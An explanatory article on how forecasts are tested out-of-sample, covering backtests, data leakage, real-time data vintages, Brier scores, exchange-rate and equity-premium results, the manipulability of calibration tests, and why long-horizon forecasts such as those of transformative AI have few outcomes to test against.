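# Testing forecasts out-of-sample when the target is the future, and how a forecaster's biases grow in models that cannot be tested

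## What does it mean to test a forecast out-of-sample?

Out-of-sample testing, the standard way to check a forecasting model, compares the model's predictions with data that were not used to build or choose it. Economists test models of growth and inflation this way, meteorologists test rain forecasts, and retailers test models of next week's sales. The method needs outcomes, which do not exist yet for a forecast about the middle of the century or about an event that has never happened. In those cases, a forecaster's own assumptions can determine the forecast, with no outcomes to correct them. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, are usually both long-range and about something that has never happened. The methods people use in such cases all borrow from ordinary out-of-sample testing, where outcomes arrive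 soon and often.

A forecast is a dated statement about something nobody has yet observed. It may be a single number (the shop will sell 10,000 units next year) or a probability (a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow). A model is the rule that turns information into forecasts. It can be an equation, a computer program or a set of assumptions in a spreadsheet. The horizon is the time between the forecast and its outcome.

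### A line, a curve and two hidden years

Suppose a shop sold 3, 4, 7 and 8 thousand units in its first four years, and 9 and 12 thousand in the next two. An analyst hides the last two years and fits two models to the first four. One is a straight line, sales = 1 + 1.8 × year. The other is a cubic curve, an equation with a constant and terms in the year, its square and its cube. The cubic has four adjustable numbers, as many as there are data points, so it can pass through every point.

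The analyst grades the predictions by squaring each one's error, the gap between prediction and outcome, and averaging the squares into a mean squared error. Squaring makes misses in either direction count as positive, and makes one big miss count more than several small ones. The last column holds a third forecast, "no change," which repeats the latest known figure.

| Year | Actual sales | Straight line | Cubic curve | No change |
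|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | |
| 3 | 7 | 6.4 | 7 | |
| 4 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | |
| 5 (held back) | 9 | 10.0 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 (held back) | 12 | 11.8 | −12 | 8 |
| Mean squared error, years 1–4 | | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Mean squared error, years 5–6 | | 0.52 | 306 | 8.5 |

In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to build it. The cubic fits the first four years perfectly but is useless on the held-back years, forecasting negative sales for year six. It fails because it follows every fluctuation in the first four years, and those fluctuations did not recur. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means matching accidents of the past data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, notes that a modeler can always get a perfect fit by using enough parameters. More plausible patterns also fade. Croushore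 (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tried to correct professional inflation forecasts for biases that were clear in-sample, but the corrections often failed to improve the forecasts out-of-sample.

How much data to hold back is a matter of judgment, and advice differs. The textbook suggests about 20 percent of the sample, and ideally at least as much as the longest forecast horizon of interest. In *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, a survey for economists, Clark and McCracken (2011) lean toward half or more, because a longer test period makes it easier to detect a real difference between models. That rule of thumb is based only on detecting such differences, and following it leaves less data for estimating the model.

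An error of 0.52 means little until it is compared with the 8.5 in the "no change" column, which a forecaster could have had with no effort. Such a naive benchmark can also be very hard to beat. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) illustrates this with a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step that averages zero. The latest value is then the best possible forecast, and any more sophisticated model that beats it over some period does so by luck. The paper describes stock prices and wind speeds as close to random walks. It also warns against judging forecasts by eye, because a no-change forecast updated every period has the same shape as the real series, one step late, and so looks excellent on a chart.

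### Moving the origin forward

The shop example has a weakness: the verdict rests on one split and two outcomes. As Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, points out, a single odd value or a sudden shift in level can make the poorer model win such a contest. The usual answer is to repeat the exercise from many starting dates. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a past date, the forecast origin, and set aside everything that came after it.
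2. Fit the model to what remains.
3. Forecast the outcome at the chosen horizon.
4. Compare the forecast with what happened, and record the error.
5. Move the origin forward and do it again, until the data run out.

If the horizon is $h$, the forecast for date $t+h$ is $\hat{y}_{t+h}$, the outcome is $y_{t+h}$, and there are $N$ origins, the final grade is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\left(y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h}\right)^2$$

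In the shop example with a one-year horizon, the analyst at year three fits a line to 3, 4 and 7 and forecasts 8.7 for year four; the outcome is 8. At year four, she refits the line with the new figure included and forecasts 10.0 for year five; the outcome is 9. At year five, she refits it again and forecasts 11.0 for year six; the outcome is 12. The line's squared errors are 0.44, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.81. The no-change forecasts from the same three years are 7, 8 and 9, with a mean squared error of 3.67. The line is again more accurate, now on three outcomes forecast from three separate dates, though three is still very few.

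Each trial of this kind is a backtest, a simulated forecast of a past outcome that uses only information available before that outcome. Some fields call it a hindcast, and economists often call it a pseudo-out-of-sample test. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) describes the rolling-origin version as the most widely accepted method for time-ordered data.

It still leaves the tester several choices. She can let the window of data grow with each step, as above, which suits short series, or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest observations, which helps when old patterns no longer hold. She can refit the model at every origin or fit it once and only feed it new data. The test period should also cover a fair range of conditions. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a comparison of methods for retail sales, uses a full year so that seasonal effects do not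 skew the result. These choices can change which method scores best. In a 2000 review, Tashman complained that researchers had never formally analyzed them, which made it hard to replicate or compare forecasting studies.

The most important rule is in step one, and it is easy to break by accident. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model or the forecaster. Hewamalage and colleagues list several ways this can happen. An analyst may smooth the whole series before splitting it into training and test data, so that each early value contains a little of the later ones. She may train one model on many series whose dates do not line up, so that a shock such as COVID-19 appears in the training data of one series before it occurs in the test data of another. Or a model that forecasts one day ahead may use averages over the whole of today, which are not available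 until midnight, too late for the people who need the forecast. Language models can also have leakage because their training text may describe the outcome.

### Using the figures that people had at the time

Economic data are open to a subtler kind of leakage because governments revise their statistics. The statistical office bases its first estimate of a quarter's growth on incomplete information and changes it as more comes in. Suppose the office first reported growth of 0.6 percent for some quarter and now lists a fall of 0.4 percent (invented numbers again). An analyst who downloads today's file and "forecasts" from that quarter gives her model a sign of recession that no one had at the time, even though every date in the file is correct.

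The remedy is to keep old versions of the data. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly snapshots, called vintages, of the main US series. Their earlier paper, *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (2000), explains that each vintage contains the data an economic analyst would have had in the middle of the quarter. The first vintage is for November 15, 1965, the next is for February 15, 1966, and most variables go back to 1947. A backtest with its origin in February 1966 should use the February 1966 vintage, including its mistakes.

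Many researchers test forecasts using later figures instead of those available at the time of each forecast. Clark and McCracken give the example of a 2003 study by Stock and Watson, who tested whether asset prices help to predict growth, inflation and similar variables, and who used data published between 2000 and 2002 for every forecast date. Strictly, this tests whether asset prices would have helped if forecasters had had the later figures all along. Stock and Watson knew this and gave their reasons, and Clark and McCracken admit to taking the same shortcut in some of their own papers. But they also cite several studies in which a model's apparent predictive power was very different once the researchers switched to the figures available at the time.

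Data revisions also complicate scoring. The US publishes successive estimates of a quarter's growth one, two and three months after the quarter ends. The tester has to choose which estimate to score the forecast against, preferably before seeing the errors.

### Live tests

A live test needs none of this reconstruction. Someone records a forecast before the outcome is known and scores it afterwards. Later data revisions cannot enter the inputs, and the forecaster cannot adjust the method to fit the outcome.

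For example, Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, compared forecasts of US output growth three quarters ahead with the growth that followed. The forecasts came from Federal Reserve staff and a panel of professional forecasters, who both make them regularly. Both sets were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007, but both badly underestimated how far output would fall in the recession of 2007–2009. Because the forecasts were recorded at the time, there is no dispute about what the forecasters predicted.

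A backtest's one large advantage over a live test is speed. An analyst can simulate forty years of forecasts in an afternoon, whereas a live test of forecasts made three quarters ahead takes three quarters to produce its first result. In practice, people use backtests to choose a model and, if they are willing to wait, live tests to find out whether they chose well.

### Scoring a probability

Rain either falls or does not, so a forecast of a 70 percent chance is never simply right or wrong. A scoring rule is a formula that grades such forecasts against what happened. The best known comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the squared error with the outcome written as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

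$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, $x_i$ the outcome and $n$ the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 70 percent forecast of rain scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry.

Brier's own illustration used ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Suppose that a forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another had said 30 percent every time. The score would be

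$$B=\frac{3\times(0.3-1)^2+7\times(0.3-0)^2}{10}=\frac{1.47+0.63}{10}=0.21$$

A flat 20 percent would have scored 0.22. The forecaster scored 0.095, so the forecasts did separate wet occasions from dry ones. (Brier counted the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so his paper has 0.42, 0.44 and 0.19.) The flat forecast is the benchmark here, as "no change" is for sales figures. Brier noted that nobody knows beforehand that it will rain on exactly three occasions in ten, so the fair benchmark is the rate in earlier weather records, even if that turns out a little wrong.

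His main worry was that forecasters would state something other than what they believed to improve their scores. The squared form prevents this. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 percent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100 percent, she scores 0 when it rains and 1 when it does not, so her expected score worsens to 0.30. In general, for a belief $q$ and a stated probability $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p=q$.

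Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Brier checked this in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Stated probabilities and observed frequencies were related but did not match, and it rained on no more than half of the occasions with a stated chance of 80 percent or higher. Even well-calibrated forecasts may not be useful. The flat 30 percent forecast is perfectly calibrated on Brier's ten occasions but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts also have to move toward 100 percent when it is going to rain and toward 0 when it is not.

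### Why every test before the outcome is a substitute

All these procedures measure errors that a model has already made, or would have made. Clark and McCracken describe the aim as learning something about a model's "unknown future accuracy." Even when a model has a good record, its future errors can only be inferred from its past ones.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 wants to predict the state of the world in 2050. She can fit her model without the last ten years of data and then test it on them, but she lived through those years. Her memory of them influences which variables she includes, which equation she finds sensible and which early results she rejects as implausible. Each time she tests another version on the same ten years, they also become a little more like data she has fitted. Only outcomes that arrive after she has finished the model are free of both problems, and she won't see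 the first one for her forecast until 2050.

Until then she can test the same method on an earlier period, or the same model at a shorter horizon. Either test may be well worth doing, but the result bears on 2050 only if the errors that far ahead resemble the errors she has been able to measure, and she has to argue for that separately. Anyone who judged the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts in 2007 had several years of good live results at the right horizon.

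## What does passing such a test prove when outcomes arrive often?

Exchange rates, interest rates and inflation figures arrive every month or quarter, so economists can test forecasts of them repeatedly. Several findings that looked solid in-sample have failed those tests, and a few have passed.

### Models that fit the past but could not forecast

Around 1980, the leading models of exchange rates explained them by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade, and they fit the data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of these models out-of-sample on the dollar's rate against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted average of currencies. All three are versions of one equation:

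$$s=a_0+a_1(m-m^*)+a_2(y-y^*)+a_3(r-r^*)+a_4(\pi-\pi^*)+a_5T+a_6T^*+u$$

$s$ is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, $m$ and $y$ are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, $r$ is the short-term interest rate, $\pi$ is expected long-run inflation, $T$ is the accumulated trade balance and $u$ is an error. Stars mark foreign values. The simplest model leaves out expected inflation and the trade balance, another leaves out only the trade balance, and the fullest keeps every term.

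Meese and Rogoff fit each model to monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to November 1976. They forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then moved the forecast origin forward a month at a time, refitting the models each time, until the data ended in June 1981. The benchmark was a random walk, which forecasts no change. A model of this kind needs next year's money supplies and interest rates to forecast next year's exchange rate, and Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual later figures. This deliberate leakage gave the models a large advantage, but the no-change forecast still did as well as any of them.

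The models' failure cannot be explained by bad estimates of their coefficients from only a few years of data. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff took a wide range of coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them, and the models still forecast poorly up to a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff could not identify any single main cause. However, a follow-up, *Was it Real?*, found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years, and a later *Comment* on exchange-rate research points to an exception for the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which follow the world prices of those countries' commodity exports even out-of-sample.

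Stock returns have a similar history. Researchers had proposed many variables that seemed to predict the equity premium, the extra return on stocks over safe assets. Goyal and Welch, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested dividend yields, interest rates and other popular candidates out-of-sample and found that the predictability almost disappeared. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 later papers on data through 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, although the data included the years the original papers had used. Of the rest, half did poorly out-of-sample. A small number still performed reasonably well.

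### Are professional forecasters biased?

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) applied the same approach to forecasters' own mistakes. Economists had reported many biases in surveys of professional forecasters. One well-known finding is that the average forecast moves too little in response to news, so when forecasters revise it upward, the outcome tends to be higher still. If that is a real and lasting bias, anyone who knows about it should be able to improve the forecasts by pushing each revision a bit further.

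Eva and Winkler tried this on forecasts three quarters ahead. At each date they estimated the bias from the data then available, corrected the forecast, and compared the corrected forecast's squared error with the original's. The table gives some of their results as the percentage by which the correction reduced total squared error. A minus sign means the correction made the forecasts worse.

| Forecast | Bias estimated from all the data | Bias estimated from data available at the time |
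|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | 3.4 | −2.3 |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Nominal GDP | 2.1 | −10.1 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.3 | −25.1 |
| Federal funds rate | 21.9 | 20.3 |

For most economic variables, the correction would have made forecasts less accurate. During the pandemic in 2020, for example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts and the correction would have cut them further, but the economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts had implied.

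Interest rates are the big exception. Rates fell for decades while forecasters kept predicting higher rates than occurred. Correcting for the average past error would have reduced the squared error for ten-year Treasury yields by about 30 percent. Another bias held up for all 23 variables in the study. Forecasters who had been above the average forecast in one quarter tended to be too high in the next, and those below it too low. Passing the out-of-sample test shows that these two patterns were stable enough for someone to have used them at the time. The in-sample tests could not distinguish them from patterns that were unstable or never existed.

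### Is the better score just luck?

One model nearly always has a lower average error than another, even if they are equally good. Diebold and Mariano proposed the usual check in 1995. Take two sets of forecasts for the same outcomes and choose a loss function $L$, such as the squared error. For each date $t$, compute the difference in loss,

$$d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t}),$$

where $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the two forecast errors. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

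$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/N}}$$

$N$ is the number of outcomes and $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the differences, adjusted because neighboring differences tend to be alike when forecasts look several periods ahead. If the forecasts are equally accurate on average and $N$ is large, the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

In the earlier shop example, an analyst forecast sales from three successive dates. The no-change forecast had squared errors of 1, 1 and 9, and the straight line had 0.44, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.56, 0 and 8. Their average is 2.85 and its standard error is about 2.58, so the test statistic is about 1.1. The line's mean squared error was less than a quarter of the no-change forecast's, but nearly all of its lead came from one year. Three outcomes are also far too few for the 1.96 threshold to mean much.

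The test compares the accuracy of two sets of forecasts. It does not establish whether either model is a true account of the economy. It doesn't need a model, so it works equally well on forecasts that people made by judgment. Hansen and Timmermann observe in *Comment*, however, that in practice economists use it mostly to compare models in backtests.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

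Suppose two economists arrive at the same equation, which fits the same forty data points. One built it after seeing all forty, and the other built it after seeing twenty and then predicted the rest. Many people would trust the second economist's equation more, though it is not obvious why the order should matter when the equation and the data are the same. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that it doesn't, because how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence, not on when someone thought of it.

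The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a partial answer in 2004. They call building a model around known data "accommodation", and its danger is overfitting. A modeler who already has all the data may have added whatever terms were needed to match it, including its random noise, but she cannot have fit the noise in data she had not seen. A successful prediction is therefore indirect evidence that the model is not overfit. This is a weaker claim than saying that predictions inherently count for more. If an outsider could see exactly how the modeler had worked, and could tell that she had guarded against overfitting, the outsider would learn nothing more from knowing whether she built the model before or after seeing the data.

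An outsider sometimes has enough information to correct for overfitting. Hansen and Timmermann work through a simple case in which an analyst fits $k$ worthless predictors to pure noise with a variance of 1. The coefficients fit the noise, so the in-sample sum of squared errors falls by $k$ on average. On fresh data the same coefficients only add error, and the sum rises by $k$ on average. The expected gap between the two is therefore $2k$. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike built a penalty of this kind into a criterion for choosing between models, which lets an analyst account for each model's extra parameters without holding back any data.

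Keynes's side of the argument is strong here, because an analyst who applies the penalty has no particular need for new data. But the penalty counts only the parameters in the model she reports, and leaves out the forty other models she tried first and dropped because they fit badly. Published papers rarely mention those models, so for a reader who can't know about them, a prediction made in advance is worth more than an equally good fit.

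### The best of a hundred worthless models

Held-back data protect against this kind of search, though less and less as the search goes on. Suppose a worthless model has a 5 percent chance of passing some test by luck. If an analyst tries 100 such models, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994.$$

With ten models, the chance that at least one passes by luck is already 40 percent. The chance is lower if the models are related, because they tend to pass or fail together. If each model's result is a score measured in standard errors, the best of 100 models with no skill will on average score about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which would look convincing if the analyst reported it alone. Once she uses the held-back sample to choose a model, it has become part of the data that she fit.

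The chance that a worthless model passes also depends on the benchmark it must beat. Hansen and Timmermann simulated 50 observations of pure noise and let an analyst pick the best combination of four worthless predictors, with a benchmark that used none. They set the passing threshold so that a single such model would pass in-sample 5 percent of the time. When the analyst could choose from 25 predictors, her best model passed in-sample more than 70 percent of the time. Out-of-sample, it passed 5 percent of the time only once she had 20 predictors to choose from, enough for 4,845 different models. Worthless predictors make forecasts of new data worse, so a model built on them is at a large disadvantage against a simple benchmark.

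That handicap makes out-of-sample tests hard to pass by chance, but some tests deliberately compensate larger models for it, and trading rules and personal judgment may have no estimated coefficients to cause it. In such cases the 99.4 percent is closer to the truth. Analysts can also search for a favorable date to begin the held-back period. Hansen and Timmermann found that for simple models this alone can more than quadruple a 5 percent rate of false positives.

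In 2000, White proposed a remedy called the reality check. The analyst resamples the data many times to estimate how far the best of all the models she tried, rather than a single model, would beat the benchmark if none were really better than it. Her best model has to beat the benchmark by more than that. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and colleagues instead estimate a "probability of backtest overfitting." The analyst cuts the history into blocks and divides the blocks into two halves in every possible way. For each division, she picks the model that does best on one half and checks how it ranks on the other. The probability is the share of divisions in which the chosen model ranks in the bottom half. If every model is worthless, it will be around 50 percent.

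Both remedies need a full list of the models tried, including those that other people tried on the same data. Nobody has such a list for US stock returns, which thousands of researchers have studied. Live tests help because nobody can search through outcomes that don't exist yet. But if 100 people with no skill enter a live test and only the winner gets attention, the winner can look skilled by chance, just as the best of 100 useless models can on past data.

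### When the world shifts

Passing a test shows that a model's errors were small under the conditions of the test period. Hendry and Clements studied what happens when those conditions change, and Hendry (2008) gives an overview in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*. Most of standard forecasting theory assumes that the model matches the process that generates the data and that this process stays the same. Without those assumptions, variables with no causal role can forecast better than the true causes.

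A made-up case shows how. Suppose that some rate $x$ has a normal level of 10 and closes half of any gap from it each month, apart from random shocks $e$ with a variance of 1:

$$x_t=10+0.5\,(x_{t-1}-10)+e_t$$

An economist has discovered exactly this equation. Her forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, the lowest possible, compared with 1.33 for the no-change forecast. Hers are more accurate because her equation is correct.

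Then the normal level moves to 20, say because of a new law, and she doesn't know. Her equation keeps pulling the forecast back toward 10. When $x$ is at 20, for example, she forecasts 15. Her forecasts are too low by 5 every month, plus or minus the random shock, so her mean squared error jumps to 26. The no-change forecast is also wrong for a few months while $x$ climbs, but then its mean squared error goes back to 1.33. The no-change forecast would win a contest run at this point, even though it contains no economics, and it would be the right choice for forecasting next month.

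Forecasters have a crude fix for this, which Hendry calls an intercept correction. The economist adds last month's error to this month's forecast. This removes the error caused by the shift but adds last month's random shock, so her mean squared error falls from 26 to 2. Before the shift, the same correction would have doubled her mean squared error.

The random walk's success in Meese and Rogoff therefore doesn't show that money supplies and interest rates have no influence on exchange rates. A model could include the right causes and still forecast worse than the random walk because of a shift. Hendry warns against choosing policy models by their forecast accuracy for the same reason. However accurate it is, a no-change forecast doesn't help a government predict the effects of raising interest rates.

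### What holding data back costs

Some econometricians think that out-of-sample testing is often a mistake. In 2015, twenty years after his own test appeared, Diebold asked why anyone would compare models this way, since splitting the sample wastes data. Inoue and Kilian had made a related point in 2005 about statistical power, the chance that a test will detect a real effect. If a test on the full sample would detect a predictor's effect 80 percent of the time, the same test on half the sample would detect it only about 51 percent of the time. A predictor that fails out-of-sample may therefore still have a real effect.

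Eva and Winkler considered whether this could explain their results. They accept that an in-sample test has more power if the researcher is confident that the model is right and stable over time. But they think this confidence is rarely justified and that unstable biases are the more likely explanation. Their evidence supports this view. Most of the corrections made the forecasts worse, often in particular episodes such as 2020, and the tests had enough power to detect the biases in interest-rate forecasts.

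Which test is better depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether interest rates have any effect on stock returns, and has reason to believe the relationship is constant, she should use all the data. If she wants to know whether an investor could have profited from it, she has to use only what the investor knew at the time. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both results. They add that when a model fits poorly in-sample but does well out-of-sample, its success is probably due to luck.

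### Passing the test while knowing nothing

The forecasters discussed so far were trying to be accurate, but one who only wants to pass the test may have an easier job. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with a simple test that checks whether a forecaster's average stated chance of rain ends up close to the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test by saying 50 percent on the first day, then 100 percent whenever her average so far is below the share of rainy days and 0 percent whenever it is above. After 100 days the two figures will differ by half a percentage point, whatever the weather.

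Each day she predicts with certainty that tomorrow will be like today, which is called a no-change forecast. If rainy and dry days alternated, she would be wrong every day after the first and get nearly the worst possible Brier score, but she would still pass the test.

A proper calibration test is stricter, because it checks each stated probability separately. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too. A later survey, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, has a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

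1. Imagine a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather and wants her to look badly calibrated.
2. Suppose that the opponent has to reveal his method first, including any dice he will roll but not how they will land. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest percent. Over a long run she will be well calibrated.
3. By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, neither side in a finite game of pure conflict gains from knowing the other's method in advance, as long as both can randomize. So the forecaster has some randomized method that works about as well when she knows nothing about her opponent's.

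The forecaster has to randomize her forecasts. If they were predictable, the opponent could make it rain whenever she put the chance of rain below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise.

In 2003 Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that meets two conditions, both of which seem reasonable to ask of a fair test. The test must reach a verdict after a finite number of periods, and it must be very likely to pass someone who states the true probabilities, whatever process produces the outcomes. A forecaster with no knowledge of that process can pass any such test with the same high probability, if she knows how the test works and can randomize. Keeping the test secret helps little, because a tester who picks at random from several good tests has in effect created another good test, and the forecaster can prepare for that one.

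Foster and Vohra explain why this is less paradoxical than it seems. A calibrated forecaster who looks back will find her past forecasts consistent with past outcomes, but that does not guarantee her next forecasts will be good.

Researchers have tried to get around the theorem by dropping one or another of its assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that the test must be fair to a forecaster who knows the truth, *whatever process produces the outcomes*. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows how a cheat can exploit this. Suppose a forecaster passes if she gives the actual weather over ten days a higher probability than some benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days. She copies the benchmark's probabilities, picks one sequence at random, lowers its probability to zero and spreads the difference over the others. She now beats the benchmark slightly on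 every sequence except the one she picked, so her chance of failing is 1 in 1,024. A tester who required a large margin would catch her, but would also fail a true expert whenever the benchmark was about right.

No meteorologist would accept a forecast that rules out one arbitrary sequence of weather. If the tester considers only forecasts that fit some theory, for example that tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's weather, the trick may no longer work. Pomatto shows that such a restriction is enough only if some weighted average of the permitted processes gives forecasts that are far from those of each process. The tester can then require forecasters to beat that average. But if the theory is wrong, the tester may reject a forecaster who knows the truth.

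Forecasters usually announce one forecast at a time, but a tester could instead demand the whole theory at the start. That means every conditional forecast, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if it rains on Tuesday and the chance if it doesn't. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts actually made along the way and is unlikely to reject the truth, even with unlimited data. They also show that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass some tests that use the theory's other forecasts as well. However, Sandroni's result still covers whole theories if the test has to end in finite time, so a tester who demands the whole theory may wait forever for a forecaster to pass.

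The proofs show that a way to cheat exists, but finding it may require an enormous amount of computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a test that is quick to run and a process for which an ignorant forecaster can pass only if they can solve computationally hard problems. This makes the theorem less worrying in practice, although a forecaster needs no computing power to fool simple tests like the one based on average rainfall.

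The reply closest to ordinary practice is to compare forecasters with each other. Pomatto describes a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) in which the tester checks which of two forecasters gave the higher probability to what happened. The test can identify the informed forecaster if at least one of the two is informed. If neither is, one may still score higher than the other.

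## Why does a distant target leave so little to test with?

Every out-of-sample test, including a comparison of two forecasters, needs outcomes. Someone who forecasts inflation a month ahead gets twelve outcomes a year, while someone who forecasts 25 years ahead gets only four in a century, and more computing power can't add any.

### Four outcomes in a hundred years

Suppose an economist's model gives an 80 percent interval for average economic growth over the next 25 years, meaning a range of the kind she claims will contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. She has a hundred years of data, which she cuts into four 25-year windows. (In practice she would have three or fewer, because she needs some early data to fit the model.) She will trust the model's intervals if they contain at least three of the four outcomes.

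If the interval is as good as she claims, and the windows are independent, the chance that it passes is

$$4(0.8)^3(0.2)+(0.8)^4\approx 0.82.$$

Now suppose the interval is much too narrow and really catches only half of all outcomes. Its chance of passing is

$$4(0.5)^3(0.5)+(0.5)^4\approx 0.31.$$

So a badly overconfident interval passes nearly a third of the time, and a correct one fails 18 percent of the time. Exactly three hits out of four is only 1.6 times as likely with the correct interval as with the overconfident one. If she required four hits out of four, the overconfident interval's chance of passing would fall to 6 percent, but the correct interval would fail 59 percent of the time.

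More windows would solve the problem. If she had 23 and required at least 16 hits, a correct interval would pass 93 percent of the time and the bad one about 5 percent of the time. Collecting 23 outcomes takes less than two years for monthly inflation forecasts but 575 years for 25-year forecasts.

### Why overlapping windows add little

Starting a new window every year gives 76 windows of 25 years in a century, but they overlap too much to be independent tests. The windows for 1919–1943 and 1920–1944, for example, share 24 of their 25 years. If the interval misses the first because of a depression or a war, it will probably miss the second and many of the next twenty for the same reason, so a single event can produce many misses.

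If each year's growth is independent of the last, the averages for two successive windows have a correlation of 0.96. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent interval's hit rate over all 76 windows is then about as precise as one over seven separate windows, which is better than the four that fit without overlapping. An analyst who treats the 76 windows as independent will report a margin of error less than a third of its true size. In economic data, good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes the overlapping windows even less informative.

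### An event that happens at most once

Some forecasts can be checked against only one outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that people will land on Mars by 2050, and another gives 60 percent. If the landing happens, the second forecaster gave it three times the probability the first did, so the evidence favors her by 3 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the first gave that outcome 80 percent and the second 40 percent, so the evidence favors him by 2 to 1. Someone who began by trusting them equally would end up 75 percent confident in her or 67 percent confident in him.

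A single outcome is weak evidence about which forecaster is better, and it could easily favor the worse one. If the true chance is 60 percent, the forecaster who said 20 percent will get the better Brier score 40 percent of the time. With eight or nine unrelated questions on which the two disagreed in the same way, the evidence would typically reach about 20 to 1. But there is only one first landing on Mars, and if it hasn't happened, nobody can score the forecasts before the deadline.

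### Six models tested at 10, 25 and 50 years

Researchers can partly get around the shortage by pooling many series. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assembled 136 annual series covering roughly 150 years each, most from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten variables, including growth in output per person, inflation, population growth and interest rates, each measured in 7 to 18 countries.

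Lunsford and West backtested six models, moving the starting point of the forecasts forward one year at a time. The first forecasts used 48 years of data, and each forecast gave a 68 percent interval for a series' average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. For economic growth, the first 25-year forecast covers 1919–1943 and the last covers 1996–2020. A well-calibrated model's intervals should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. Lunsford and West chose 68 percent over the more usual 90 or 95 because outcomes fall outside a 95 percent interval so rarely that even 150 years of data would include too few misses.

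All six models use only the past values of the series itself:

- The constant-average model treats each year as an independent draw around the historical average.
- The partial-return model, which economists call an AR(1), closes a fixed share of any gap from the average each year.
- The random walk forecasts no change from the latest value, with a range that widens quickly over time.
- Three models by the economists Müller and Watson summarize the past with a small number of slow waves and ignore faster fluctuations. One version assumes that the series returns to a stable average and another that it wanders like a random walk. The flexible version weighs up a range of possibilities, mostly between those two.

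Lunsford and West separated series that tend to return to a stable average, such as growth, inflation and stock returns, from those that tend to wander, such as interest rates, exchange rates and the share of output that goes to investment. The table shows the median percentage of outcomes that fell within each model's forecast range. The target is 68%.

| Model | Returning, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | Wandering, 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
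|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 50 | 42 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Partial return | 70 | 66 | 54 | 55 | 40 | 31 |
| Random walk | 95 | 98 | 100 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| Slow waves, returning | 64 | 58 | 49 | 35 | 22 | 12 |
| Slow waves, wandering | 77 | 86 | 92 | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Slow waves, flexible | 73 | 67 | 58 | 56 | 39 | 33 |

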